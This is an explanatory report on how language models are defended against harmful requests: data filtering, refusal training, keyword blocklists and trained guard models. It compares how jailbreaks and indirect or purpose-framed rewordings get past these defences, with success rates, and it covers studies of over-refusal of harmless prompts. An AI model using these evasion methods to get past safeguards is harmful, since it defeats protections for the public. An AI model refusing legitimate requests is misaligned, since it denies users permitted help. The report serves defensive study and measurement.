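# Filtering and refusal training as defences against harmful requests to language models

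## What the three defences are and how their failure is measured

A large language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. People type a request, called a prompt, and the model writes an answer. Most prompts are harmless, but a few are requests for help with things developers want to prevent, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into computer systems. Developers have three main ways to keep a model from helping. Data filtering removes documents on hazardous subjects before the model learns from them. Refusal training teaches the model to decline harmful requests. Filters, which are separate from the model, check prompts and answers and block harmful ones. All three sometimes fail, and published failure rates are hard to compare because researchers count failures in different ways.

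### From the request to the answer

The first defence, data filtering, takes place just before pretraining, the stage in which a model picks up most of its knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by over 100 independent experts, describes pretraining as one of several stages in building a model. The model processes billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) whenever it predicts badly. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. If the developer has removed the right documents beforehand, the model knows little about how to grow a dangerous pathogen, for example, however a user words the question.

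Dropping the right documents is hard at this scale. The collection spans many languages, automatic sorting makes mistakes, and the same virology paper can help both a vaccine researcher and an attacker. Filtering is still worth trying because, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, developers struggle to remove knowledge once a model has learned it.

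Refusal training is a kind of fine-tuning, a much smaller round of training on chosen material that follows pretraining. The developer can show the model example requests with the right answers, including refusals, or can let it produce answers and reward the ones that human raters prefer. Many developers also add known attacks to the training material. This helps against those attacks and similar ones, but the developer needs an example of a failure before training against it, so new attacks tend to appear before the training that counters them. Refusal training also leaves most of the model's knowledge in place, so a model that refuses to discuss a pathogen may still contain the information.

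Filters act while the user waits. A prompt filter checks the request before the model answers it. The simplest kind is a blocklist, which rejects text containing listed words or phrases. A guard model is more flexible: it is a separate, usually smaller, model whose only job is to label prompts or answers safe or unsafe. An output filter checks the answer before or while the user sees it. Some systems add a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, write the path of a prompt P as

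$$\text{Filter}(\text{LLM}(\text{Filter}(P)))$$

where LLM stands for the language model. The inner filter sees the prompt and the outer one sees the answer. The request about the pathogen succeeds only if the first filter passes it, the model agrees to answer and knows enough to do so, and the second filter passes the result. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, compare such layers to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes of its own. The comparison is reassuring only as long as the holes fall in different places, and a determined attacker goes looking for the spot where they line up.

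### Who controls each defence

The developer does the data filtering and refusal training, and the effects of both are stored in the model's weights. A filter is a separate program that runs alongside the model, so whoever runs the model controls it.

The provider of a closed model is its developer or a company the developer works with. Users reach the model through a website or a programming interface, and every prompt passes through the provider's computers. The provider can therefore watch for misuse, close accounts, tighten a filter or withdraw the model. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI returned GPT-4o to an earlier version after outside testers found that an update made it flatter users excessively and encourage self-harm.

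An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Users choose which other programs to run alongside it, and they need no skill to drop the developer's filters, because they can leave them switched off. OpenAI's *gpt oss model card*, which accompanied the company's 2025 open-weight release, says that after release OpenAI can neither add protections nor revoke access. Businesses that want the protections of OpenAI's own products may have to build them themselves. Casper and colleagues put downloads of the larger gpt-oss model from one hosting site at over 3 million a month. Removing a model from a site does not affect the copies people already have.

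Someone who downloads an open-weight model gets only the defences built into its weights, and can retrain those weights. People have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any safeguard, so the realistic aim is to make removing it burdensome. Data filtering tends to withstand further training for longer than refusal training does, because the attacker has to supply the missing knowledge.

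### Thresholds and false alarms

A guard model usually scores how likely a text is to be harmful. The operator picks a threshold, and the system blocks any text that scores above it. Sharma and colleagues' output filter updates the score with every token (a word or piece of a word) and cuts off the answer once the score passes the threshold.

Lowering a filter's threshold catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones, so reducing both kinds of error takes a better classifier. The false positive rate is the share of harmless requests that a filter blocks. Developers often decide how much blocking users will tolerate, then set the threshold to match. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set some of their thresholds in *Constitutional Classifiers++* so that the filter refused 0.1% of the exchanges in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

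Because harmful requests are rare, a filter with a false positive rate of only 1% can still block far more harmless prompts than harmful ones. Suppose a service receives 100,000 prompts, of which exactly one is harmful. The filter will block about 1,000 of the harmless prompts, so even if it also blocks the harmful one, a person reviewing the blocked prompts will find about 1,000 harmless prompts and one harmful one.

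At a false positive rate of 0.05%, the same 100,000 prompts produce about 50 false alarms, so 950 fewer people have a reasonable question refused. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic's production system refuses the same share of real traffic, though their figure includes justified refusals and so is not strictly a false positive rate. If the filter also catches the harmful prompt, it blocks 51 prompts in total, which one person can read in an afternoon. The false positive rate does not show whether the filter catches that prompt, since a filter that blocks nothing has a rate of zero.

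Models make the same kind of mistake without any filter when they refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, which is called over-refusal. XSTest, the first test set made for it, contained 250 safe prompts that look alarming on the surface. The later OR-Bench had 80,000 prompts, and among the 32 models tested on it, those with stronger safety training tended to over-refuse more. Over-refusal was still a problem in May 2026, when *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models the same 141 protein-design prompts. Each set of three prompts posed the same task about an ordinary human protein, a protein from a serious pathogen, and a toxin or a protein from a tightly controlled organism. Refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6% across the models.

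A model may have a high refusal rate on such a test only because it tends to refuse biology questions. Weidener and colleagues therefore also used Youden's J, which here is the share of high-risk prompts a model refuses minus the share of harmless prompts it refuses. xAI's Grok 4.20 had the best score, 0.787, but ranked only seventh by overall refusals. This measure also needs some care, because the high-risk prompts were plausible research tasks, and it isn't obvious that a model should refuse them. It is also hard to tell from outside whether the model or a filter around it refused a prompt. Nearly all the refusals from Anthropic's models had the same reason code, which looks more like a stock response than a judgement on each prompt.

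### What counts as a successful attack

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model or its filters to allow what the developer wants them to block. Xin and colleagues count a jailbreak as successful only if it passes both filters and the answer is harmful. Many earlier studies tested attacks on the model alone, so their success rates are probably higher than the same attacks would achieve against a finished product.

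A universal jailbreak is one technique that works on most harmful requests in a domain, such as chemical weapons. Sharma and colleagues focus on these because a person without training would need detailed answers to a long series of questions and could not check them, so a single answer would be of little use. Studies define "most" differently, so a technique could count as universal in one but not in another. Sharma and colleagues gave their testers ten questions and looked for a technique that got the model to answer all of them in sufficient detail. The research nonprofit FAR.AI (2026), in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, requires success on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain.

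The commonest number in this literature is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer. It looks simple, but Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show how much it hides. The rate counts requests, and an attacker may get many tries at each. If a single try works with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K tries is

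$$1-(1-p)^K$$

With p at 1% and K at 392, that comes to 98%. The figure of 392 is from a published comparison on one of Meta's Llama 2 models, where one method was scored on the best of 392 answers to each request and its rival on a single answer. The reported rates, 89% and 31%, are therefore very weak evidence of which method is better. Chouldechova and colleagues also asked a Llama 2 model harmful questions 50 times each, with no jailbreak and with the randomness of its answers turned up. At least one try succeeded for 83% of the questions. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier survey had reached 88% on that model, with somewhat different scoring.

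Scoring introduces its own errors. Another language model usually judges whether an answer is harmful. If two systems each comply with exactly half of all harmful requests, a judge that is right 80% of the time on each can still report 46% for one and 60% for the other. This happens when most of its errors are missed harmful answers for the first system and false alarms for the second. The test requests can also be flawed. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the "harmful" prompts in one well-known set included a request for tips on using adult dating apps.

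### Fixed tests and attackers who adapt

The easiest way to test a defence is to run a fixed list of known attacks against it. Anyone can repeat the test, and it shows whether the defence stops attacks people have already tried. But the attacks on the list are usually older than the defence, and sometimes the developer has trained the defence on them.

A real attacker can watch how a defence responds and change the attack. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences this way, using automated search and human participants. Their automated attacks repeatedly propose an input, observe the system's response, and use the result to propose a better input. The original studies had mostly reported attack success rates near zero, but the rate rose above 90% for most of the 12 defences when attackers adapted. For two defences that rearrange or mark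 the text around the user's instructions, it rose from as low as 1% on a fixed test to over 95%.

Some of those defences, including these two, guard against prompt injection, in which a third party hides instructions in a web page or email that the model reads. A later paper on that problem, *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), reports the same gap. Fixed attacks rarely succeeded against some defences, but adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time. The comparison probably exaggerates the gap, because the adaptive figure comes from 40 cases already known to be vulnerable and the fixed one from 420 cases.

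Xin and colleagues found that at least one filter could detect nearly every jailbreak they tried. But they used published attacks, which mostly target the model rather than the filters. The result is therefore good evidence of how filters perform against people who copy an attack from the internet, but weaker evidence of how they perform against someone who knows the filter is there.

Adaptive tests can overstate how easily actual attackers would break a defence. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers large computing budgets because they wanted to know whether a defence could fail, not what breaking it would cost. Actual attackers have limited money and time, and a provider may close their accounts. FAR.AI therefore measures robustness as the estimated dollar cost of finding a universal jailbreak with its own toolkit. It treats a good result as a minimum, since a more skilled attacker may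 succeed where the toolkit failed.

### When a refusal prevents anything

A refusal counts as a success for the defence only if the model would otherwise have given useful harmful help. If a small model knows no chemistry, its refusal to explain a nerve agent has protected nobody. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, separate the two conditions for harm: the model has to be willing to answer and capable of answering well. Their score for each answer is

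$$(1-\text{refused})\times\frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2}$$

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and the other two terms run from 0 to 1. A refusal scores zero, and so does an answer with nothing specific or convincing in it. Many older studies had counted every answer that wasn't a refusal as a successful jailbreak. One of them reported a 43% success rate against GPT-4 from translating requests into a little-used language. When Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce it, most of the answers they got were empty or incoherent.

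The natural baseline is the same model without safeguards. Cunningham and colleagues grade answers against a checklist of technical details and count an answer as harmful if it satisfies at least half as many items as the unprotected model's answer. Where no unprotected version exists, researchers need another way to tell whether a model refused or didn't know the answer. *LJ-Bench* (2026), a test built around US criminal law, gave the small model Gemma-2B low scores for harmfulness, which could have meant either. A check showed that the low scores came mainly from refusals, since the model had refused between 62.9% and 92.4% of requests, depending on the attack, and could give detailed answers when its safeguards failed.

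Jailbreaking can make a model less capable, but this effect has shrunk as models have improved. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured it safely by training models to refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as mathematics problems, and then jailbreaking them. Accuracy fell by as much as 92%. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, ran 28 jailbreaks on five Anthropic models and tested the models on biology and other science questions. The weakest model, Haiku 4.5, lost 33.1% of its performance on average, while the strongest, Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning effort, lost 7.7%. Developers can no longer assume that a jailbroken model will be much less capable.

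To evaluate data filtering, testers have to measure the model's knowledge of the filtered subject, and how much that knowledge increases after someone has tried to teach it more. A refusal rate is the wrong measure because a model that never learned the relevant virology may answer a harmful request with nonsense instead of refusing it.

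## Keyword lists: GitHub Copilot's blocked words and China's required list

A blocklist takes very little work to build. A program splits each prompt into words and looks them up in the list. There is no score to compute or threshold to set, and the operator can change what the filter blocks by editing a text file. GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where programmers store and share code, put a blocklist in its coding assistant and kept the contents hidden. The Chinese authorities have published instructions for building one.

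### The list inside GitHub Copilot

GitHub Copilot suggests code while a programmer types. In 2021 Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a computer scientist at New York University, found that Copilot came with a list of about 1,170 blocked words. According to NYU's *Banned*, a summary of the finding, Copilot would not respond to a listed word or suggest one, so the list filtered both prompts and outputs.

Anyone who opened the list would have seen only numbers, because GitHub had replaced each word with a hash, a number computed from its characters. Dolan-Gavitt (2021), in *JtR cracker for Copilot slur list hash format*, published code that reproduces the calculation. It starts from a fixed number and takes in one character at a time:

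$$h_i = (33\,h_{i-1} \bmod 2^{32}) \oplus c_i$$

Here $c_i$ is the code number of the word's i-th character, and ⊕ combines two numbers bit by bit. The last value is the word's hash. Copilot could hash the words in a prompt and compare their hashes with the stored ones, so it never needed the list in readable form.

Hashing hides a word from casual readers, but someone can still find it by hashing guesses until one matches. GitHub also left out the salt, extra data that makes an attacker repeat the work for every entry, so each guess could be compared with the whole list at once. A second program, which Dolan-Gavitt posted under the username moyix, could try all of the roughly 3.7 quadrillion strings of eleven lower-case letters on a graphics card. A commenter soon found a shortcut that took about a minute on an ordinary processor.

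A person still has to pick out the word GitHub probably meant from the strings that match each hash. There are only about 4.3 billion possible hashes, so each one matches some 850,000 eleven-letter strings on average, nearly all of them gibberish. Copilot could also have blocked an innocent word because it happened to share a hash with a listed one. With 1,170 entries, that should happen to roughly one word in 3.7 million, so the mistakes people noticed almost certainly came from words GitHub had listed on purpose.

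Besides offensive terms, the list contained "Israel", "Palestine", "communist", "liberal" and "socialist". Dolan-Gavitt called it "really just a list of bad words" and thought some entries were there more to spare GitHub embarrassment than to protect users. A programmer typing a list of countries would have triggered the filter. In *Copilot stops working on gender related subjects*, an undated discussion on GitHub's site, users complained that the assistant stopped making suggestions in code containing "gender" or "sex". One of them worked in the fashion industry, where age and gender are ordinary database categories. Another suggested getting around the block by altering the name slightly, which anyone trying to evade the filter could also do.

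GitHub has since described its filters in more general terms. In a 2024 FAQ, it said that Copilot blocked offensive language in prompts and avoided making suggestions in "sensitive contexts". GitHub also said it was working on more intelligent detection. In later documentation, it says that Copilot Chat may include a system that scans prompts and responses for harmful content. It is unclear whether GitHub still uses any of the 2021 list.

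### What the Chinese rules ask for

China's official texts are less strict about the size of generative AI providers' keyword libraries than the reported minimum of 10,000 entries suggests. The first is *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) from TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity. Providers assess their services against it when they register with the authorities. Under this document, the library "shall" be comprehensive but its size "should" be at least 10,000 keywords, and provisions with "should" are recommendations that do not affect the overall result. A provider without any library would fail the requirement for a comprehensive one, but a provider with 9,000 well-chosen entries could pass.

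The library has to cover 17 risks. Eight concern content such as incitement to subversion, separatism, terrorism and obscenity, and TC260 recommends at least 200 keywords for each. The other nine are kinds of discrimination, with at least 100 keywords each. These minimums add up to 2,500, and the provider chooses the remaining three quarters of the library. TC260 recommends updating the library at least once a week. It tells providers to watch for the use of AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons, but it sets no number of keywords for either. The list is mainly a tool for controlling political and offensive speech and wasn't designed as a defence against weapons requests.

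In April 2025, the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued a national standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), also known as GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect that November. The 10,000-keyword figure appears in an appendix marked "for reference", among the preparations for a safety assessment, and a catalogue entry classes the whole standard as recommended. The main text still tells providers to check what users type using "keywords, classification models, and other means", but sets no minimum size for the keyword list. It also tells them to suspend service to users who repeatedly enter prohibited material. The 2024 document set the limit at three times in a row or five times in a day, but the 2025 standard lets providers choose and announce their own.

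Translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology doubt that the government can enforce the standard's stricter measures, given how fiercely Chinese AI companies compete. A company seeking approval still has a good reason to collect 10,000 keywords, since an assessor may well use the appendix.

Besides keywords, both documents describe a bank of at least 500 questions that a model should refuse and another 500 that it should answer. The second bank covers subjects such as China's political system, history, ethnicity and gender, which a crude blocklist would probably block. Testers draw at least 300 questions from each bank. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first sample and at most 5% of the second, or 15 questions out of 300.

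The documents also require people to check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data, 96% of which must be free of the listed risks. Automatic checks with keyword lists, classifiers or similar tools must then cover at least a tenth of the data, and 98% of that sample must pass. The higher threshold makes sense if automatic tools miss some of what a human reader would notice. Providers also may not use any source in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy".

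### A million ways to spell gooseberry

Suppose the operator of a gardening chatbot wants to stop all discussion of gooseberries and puts "gooseberry" on a blocklist. The word has ten letters. If each can appear in four forms (small, capital, accented, or replaced by a symbol that looks similar), the number of possible spellings is

$$4^{10} = 1{,}048{,}576$$

A person could recognise the fruit in most of them, but an exact match finds only one. Listing every such spelling of 1,170 ten-letter words would take more than 1.2 billion entries.

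The usual remedy is to normalise the text, which means converting it to a standard form before checking it against the list. Treating capitals as small letters leaves three forms of each letter and 59,049 spellings. Removing accents reduces this to 1,024, and replacing the lookalike symbols leaves one. A few lines of code therefore replace a million list entries, at least for the variations the programmer thought of.

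Microsoft ran into one of these variations in early 2026, when it blocked the mocking name "Microslop" in the Discord chat server for its Copilot assistant. PC Gamer's *Microsoft banned the word 'Microslop' in its Copilot Discord server* reports that users initially got past the filter by typing a zero in place of the "o". Microsoft said it had added temporary filters against spam, and then locked the server while it worked on something stronger. The filter covered a chat room, not a language model, but any filter that looks for an exact match would miss the same substitution.

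Normalising doesn't help when the blocked word isn't in the prompt. A user can ask about the tart green berry that grows on thorny bushes, or write "Stachelbeere", the German name. In a longer conversation, "the fruit you just mentioned" is enough. The operator wants to block a subject, but a blocklist only compares strings of characters, and no fixed set of strings covers every way to refer to a subject. The language model behind the filter can usually work out what the user means, so a reworded request can still get an answer.

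### Innocent text and unfinished lists

A keyword list also blocks harmless text because it matches strings rather than meanings. In British English, to "play gooseberry" is to be the unwanted third person on a date. If someone asks the gardening chatbot how to stop playing gooseberry, the filter will reject the question even though it isn't about fruit.

Real lists can block serious discussion along with abuse. *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration* (2021) collects sentences from a news dataset that contain words on common blocklists. One is an openly hateful remark about gay people. Another, which contains the word "gays", is a question about whether gay people lack political power. A list that rejects both fails to distinguish a political question from an insult. Blocklists used to filter training documents have the same problem. *Documenting Large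 Webtext Corpora* (2021) explains that the makers of one large collection of web text dropped every page containing any word on a list that included "sex".

Lengthening the list stops more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones, and shortening it does the opposite, much as moving a guard model's threshold does. Many of the words an operator might add also have innocent uses, and whichever words are chosen, the filter doesn't check the rest of the sentence.

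Security engineers have a general objection to blocklists, which is that someone has to keep adding to them for as long as other people can invent bad things. It is often safer to list what is allowed and reject everything else. A company can do that with the programs its staff may install, but the makers of a general chatbot can't list every acceptable question in advance.

There is also no obvious point at which to stop adding words to a list. *How to Do Things with Deep Learning Code* (2023) describes two early text generators with lists of very different lengths. The game *AI Dungeon* replaced 114 profane words with asterisks, and its list didn't include "goddamned". Another generator screened for hate speech with 5,763,399 words and phrases, but even a list that long can't include phrases nobody has thought of yet.

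### Words and intent in the Four-Checkpoint study

Respelling defeats a plain list, but it has become a poor way of getting past the leading models. Dhahbi and Thimmaraju (2026), in *Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses*, compared it with other kinds of rewording. Their framework has four "checkpoints", because a system can check the request or the answer, and can check either one for particular words or for harmful intent. They reworded 81 harmful requests in up to 13 ways, each aimed at one checkpoint, and sent them to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. This produced 3,312 test cases, including the requests in their original wording.

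A language model graded each answer from 0 for a complete refusal to 3 for full compliance. Dhahbi and Thimmaraju divided the grades by three and averaged them, so an answer that revealed only a few details counted as a third of a success. Rewordings aimed at literal checks of the request scored 13% on this severity-weighted measure, while those aimed at checks of intent, which gave the request a respectable purpose, scored 60%.

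| How the request was worded | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly | 7.4% | 7.4% | 21.4% |
| With letters replaced | 6.6% | 5.3% | 14.8% |
| Split into pieces | 7.0% | 4.5% | 15.6% |
| With euphemisms | 16.5% | 15.2% | 34.2% |
| With a respectable purpose | 62% | 45% | 72% |

Replacing letters or splitting up the request worked slightly less well than asking plainly, by less than one full answer out of 81 for GPT-5 and about five for Gemini. Dhahbi and Thimmaraju read some of the answers and found that the models detected these techniques. Claude once wrote that the user was breaking the request into parts, and then refused. Euphemisms, which change the words but keep normal spelling, roughly doubled the score for GPT-5 and Claude.

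Dhahbi and Thimmaraju tested whole systems from the outside and never tested a keyword filter by itself, so their results don't show that keyword filters are now strong and everything else is weak. A plain blocklist would have missed the respelled words, so the models probably caught them by working out what the text meant. Refusal training can also leave a model too dependent on vocabulary, but the model doesn't need an exact match. The study is better evidence that models can recognise disguised spellings than that keyword lists work.

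The 60% figure also counts partial answers as successes. If only full compliance counts, the average success rate is about 6% for rewordings aimed at literal checks and 14% for those aimed at intent. For Claude it is 3% in both cases. Most of the gap therefore consists of partial answers, which are harder to grade. The grading model was given only the general category of harm, not the original request, so it could not directly tell how much of the requested information an answer contained. Its grades matched human grades on 91 of 100 answers. Stating a respectable purpose clearly gets more out of these models than respelling a word, but how much more depends heavily on the scoring.

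Rewordings designed to get past checks on the model's answer scored even higher, between 72% and 79%. But they also gave the request a respectable purpose, so their scores don't measure the weakness of output checks alone.

### What a list is good for

Keyword lists remain in use because they take almost no computing power to run. In a hash table, finding a word among 10,000 entries takes about as long as finding it among ten. An operator who learns of a new term can block it within minutes, without retraining a model. A list is also small enough to store on a phone. For models that run on a user's own device, the 2025 Chinese standard calls for tools such as keyword libraries to check the output and to be updated whenever the device is online.

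A blocked prompt is also easy to explain, because anyone with the list can find the word that triggered the block. Dhahbi and Thimmaraju describe literal checks as "fast and interpretable" and recommend normalising the text before running them. GitHub gave up much of this advantage by hashing its list. Users had to guess why the assistant had stopped responding, and a researcher had to write password-cracking code to find out which words were on the list.

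Lists work best on strings with almost no innocent uses, such as the exact text of a jailbreak copied from a website. For more ambiguous words, the operator can send the prompt to a guard model instead of rejecting it. If the list flags 2,000 prompts out of 100,000, the guard model, which is slower and more expensive, has only 2,000 to check. But a harmful prompt with no listed words never reaches the guard model. An operator who can afford it does better to run the guard model on every prompt and keep the list for strings already known to be harmful.

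## Trained filters: 647 harmful requests, each worded three ways

Unlike a blocklist, a guard model can learn to recognise harmful requests by their meaning. On standard tests, the best guard models catch most harmful requests. But a filter prevents harm only when it blocks requests the model would have answered, and Karne (2026) found in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* that filters do worst on those requests.

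### How a guard model learns

A guard model learns its rules from examples instead of having them written out by hand. Its developer writes a policy, collects correctly labelled texts, and fine-tunes an existing language model to produce those labels. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from the Qwen team at the Chinese technology company Alibaba, describes this process. The policy lists nine kinds of unsafe prompt, including violence, self-harm, copyright violation and attempts at jailbreaking. The training set has over 1.19 million labelled prompts and answers.

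To get that many prompts, the team had language models write new ones from a few starting examples in each category, sometimes with an instruction to include a keyword such as "TNT". Models with refusal training rarely write unsafe answers, so the team got those from a model without it. Several Qwen models then voted on the labels. Compared with human labels, their votes had an F1 score above 0.9 out of 1. F1 is high only if few harmful texts are missed and few harmless ones are flagged.

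Training sets have grown quickly. A table in *TRACE* (2026), a safety test for reasoning models, lists 13,997 examples for Meta's first Llama Guard in 2023, 86,759 for WildGuard in 2024 and 2.80 million for YuFeng-XGuard in 2026. On seven English test sets, the largest Qwen3Guard averaged an F1 of 90.0 out of 100 and Llama Guard 3 averaged 79.4. The comparison slightly favours Qwen3Guard, because its average uses whichever of its two settings scored better on each test set.

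A guard model should outperform a blocklist because its underlying language model learned a great deal about words in pretraining, such as that "Stachelbeere" means gooseberry. One labelled example can therefore teach it about many wordings. But it may learn a shortcut instead. If many unsafe examples begin with "How to make", the guard may start flagging recipes. The Qwen team tried to prevent this with pairs such as "How to make a bomb", labelled unsafe, and "How to make a cake", labelled safe. The pair teaches the guard to ignore "make", but the guard could still label both prompts correctly by checking only for "bomb", as a blocklist would.

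### Two favourable results

Xin and colleagues tested six filters on prompts that ten published attacks generated from 417 harmful requests, and on 417 harmless requests on matching topics. The strongest useful filter was o3, a general reasoning model from OpenAI that they asked to judge each text. It let through under 5% of attack prompts in most combinations of attack and target model. Llama Guard let through between 0% and 48%.

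Their main finding, that at least one filter caught nearly every attack, is weaker than it sounds. One of the six filters, PromptGuard, also flagged practically all of the harmless requests, so its catches mean little. The finding depends mainly on o3, which flagged 99% of the harmful requests in their plain form and 14% of the harmless ones. Llama Guard flagged 96% and 6%. The harmless requests were deliberately tricky and included a tutorial on the history of bomb technology and a poem about the Holocaust. Xin and colleagues concluded that filters still react to certain words even in innocent contexts. Checking one conversation with o3 took about seven seconds and cost about a cent, while Llama Guard took 0.03 seconds.

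Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, measured how many harmful prompts a language model answered with and without a filter. The filter was Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe AI. A developer gives Jev a question, such as whether a prompt is harmful, and it returns a probability for each possible answer rather than text. They put it in front of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, and sent 720 harmful prompts. Qwen answered 527 of them without the filter and 17 when Jev blocked every prompt it rated at least 50% likely to be harmful.

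With Jev, the system also refused more harmless prompts. It refused 27 of the 250 safe prompts in XSTest, up from 3 without the filter. In *Same Attack, Different Judge*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) found the same tendency on harmless requests written to resemble harmful ones. Jev flagged 27% of them, compared with 9% to 17% for general language models doing the same job.

Cognetti and Krishnamachari also tried having Jev let doubtful prompts through and then check the answers. This system refused only 10 safe prompts but answered 40 harmful ones. Simply raising the original filter's threshold did slightly better: it also refused 10 safe prompts but answered about 33 harmful ones. These counts treat any reply without a stock refusal phrase as an answer. When one of the researchers read 40 of the unfiltered replies to harmful prompts, 34 were harmful.

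### Counting the requests a model would answer

Karne measured recall, the share of harmful requests a filter flags, separately for the requests a model answers and the ones it refuses.

The experiment used 647 harmful requests from three public test sets, each in a blunt, a direct and an indirect version. One version was the original request, and Claude Opus 5 wrote the other two. A blunt request states its aim outright, a direct one names it in neutral words, and an indirect one only implies it. For example, a blunt request to the gardening chatbot might ask how to steal a neighbour's gooseberries and get away with it, while an indirect one might ask how a neighbour's bushes could end up empty overnight.

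Two language models checked that the three versions in each set had the same intent. Two people then checked 100 of the sets. One found the intent unchanged in 97 of them, and the other in all 100. They usually agreed on which version was indirect, but they put all three in the expected order only about a third of the time, so the distinction between direct and blunt wording is unclear. The distinction between indirect wording and the other two is more reliable.

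Google's open-weight model Gemma-4-31B answered 12 of the 647 requests when they were blunt, 71 when they were direct and 340 when they were indirect. Karne asked each version eight times and counted it as answered if Gemma complied even once. Gemma refused 344 requests in their blunt form but answered them in their direct or indirect form.

To check whether the softer versions were just milder questions that deserved an answer, Karne graded each answer against the original request. For 297 of the 344 requests, two automatic graders both classed at least one of Gemma's answers as harmful. Two people who read a sample of about 200 answers judged nearly all of them harmful. Researchers already knew that rewording, such as a change of tense, can get past refusal training. Karne added a measurement of how the same rewording affects filters.

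Karne set each guard's threshold so that it flagged 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts from WildChat. The middle columns of the table compare the guards' results on indirect requests that Gemma answered and on those it refused.

| Guard | Flagged: indirect | Flagged: direct | Flagged: blunt | Recall, indirect and answered | Recall, indirect and refused | Missed, of the 344 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
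| Llama Guard 3 | 15% | 77% | 94% | 4% | 26% | 321 |
| Qwen3Guard | 40% | 89% | 99% | 26% | 55% | 245 |
| WildGuard | 54% | 88% | 99% | 47% | 63% | 177 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 59% | 74% | 76% | 55% | 63% | 153 |

All four guards flag fewer requests as the wording softens, while Gemma answers more. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard missed the fewest requests. Among indirect requests, it caught almost as large a share of those Gemma answered as of those Gemma refused, but among direct requests it caught 39% of those Gemma answered and 78% of those it refused. Its results are also less steady than the other guards' because its scores are so close to the maximum that rounding noise determines some verdicts, so Karne had to take the majority of three runs.

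Changing the threshold helps some guards a lot. With thresholds that flag up to 10% of harmless prompts, WildGuard misses 39 of the 344 requests instead of 177, but Llama Guard 3 still misses 272. Few operators would accept a false positive rate of 10%. At 0.1%, the rate Cunningham and colleagues used for some of their thresholds, WildGuard misses 298 and Qwen3Guard misses all 344.

In each of the eight kinds of harm Karne examined, the four guards together caught a larger share of the requests Gemma refused than of those it answered. This suggests that the gap doesn't arise just because Gemma answers less serious requests, which a guard might reasonably rate lower. Severity also can't explain why a guard flags the blunt version of a request but passes the indirect version. With Qwen3-32B as the target instead of Gemma, three of the guards showed the same gap on indirect requests, while gpt-oss-safeguard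 caught equal shares of refused and answered requests. Even so, it missed 195 of the 470 requests that Qwen3-32B answered only when they were worded more softly.

### Explicit wording as a sign of harm

Karne looked for the cause in the models' activations. Karne averaged the activations for a set of harmful prompts and for a set of harmless ones, then took the direction from the harmless average to the harmful one. How far a new prompt lies along this "harm direction" roughly indicates how harmful the model represents it as being. Karne measured this distance in standard deviations of ordinary prompts.

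The harmfulness measured inside Gemma fell by an average of 3.8 standard deviations between the blunt version of the 344 requests and the softer version that Gemma answered. The same measurement inside Qwen3Guard fell by 2.1. Softer wording made the requests register as less harmful in both models, although the intent hadn't changed, which explains why a guard tends to miss the requests that get past refusal training.

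Probes use the protected model's activations instead of the text, so if the harm signal in those activations weakens, the probe's score drops too. Karne tested three such filters, and they missed between 259 and 270 of the 344 requests, more than every guard except Llama Guard 3. One of them, Latent Guard, is little more than a threshold on the harm direction. To keep false alarms at 1%, the threshold has to be 2.1 standard deviations above ordinary prompts. The indirect requests that Gemma refused averaged 3.1, but the ones it answered averaged 1.2, and most of those fell below the threshold.

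These measurements show that wording and verdict move together, but something else could be driving both. Karne therefore changed the activations directly, a technique known as steering. Half of the requests supplied the average shift in Qwen3Guard's activations from an indirect version to a blunt one. Karne then added that shift to the activations for indirect requests from the other half that Gemma had answered:

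$$h' = h + \alpha\, s\, e$$

Here h is the original activations, e is the direction of the shift and s is its average size. Setting α to 1 imitates a full step from indirect to blunt wording without changing the prompt's text.

Qwen3Guard flagged 26% of these requests with no shift, 57% after a fifth of a step, 91% after half a step and 100% after a full step. A random shift of the same size made almost no difference. To test whether the shift worked only because it carried information about harm, Karne removed the part that ran along the harm direction. A full step still led the guard to flag 85%. Karne also measured the shift on 450 harmless requests, each worded three ways, and this shift led the guard to flag 96% of the harmful requests.

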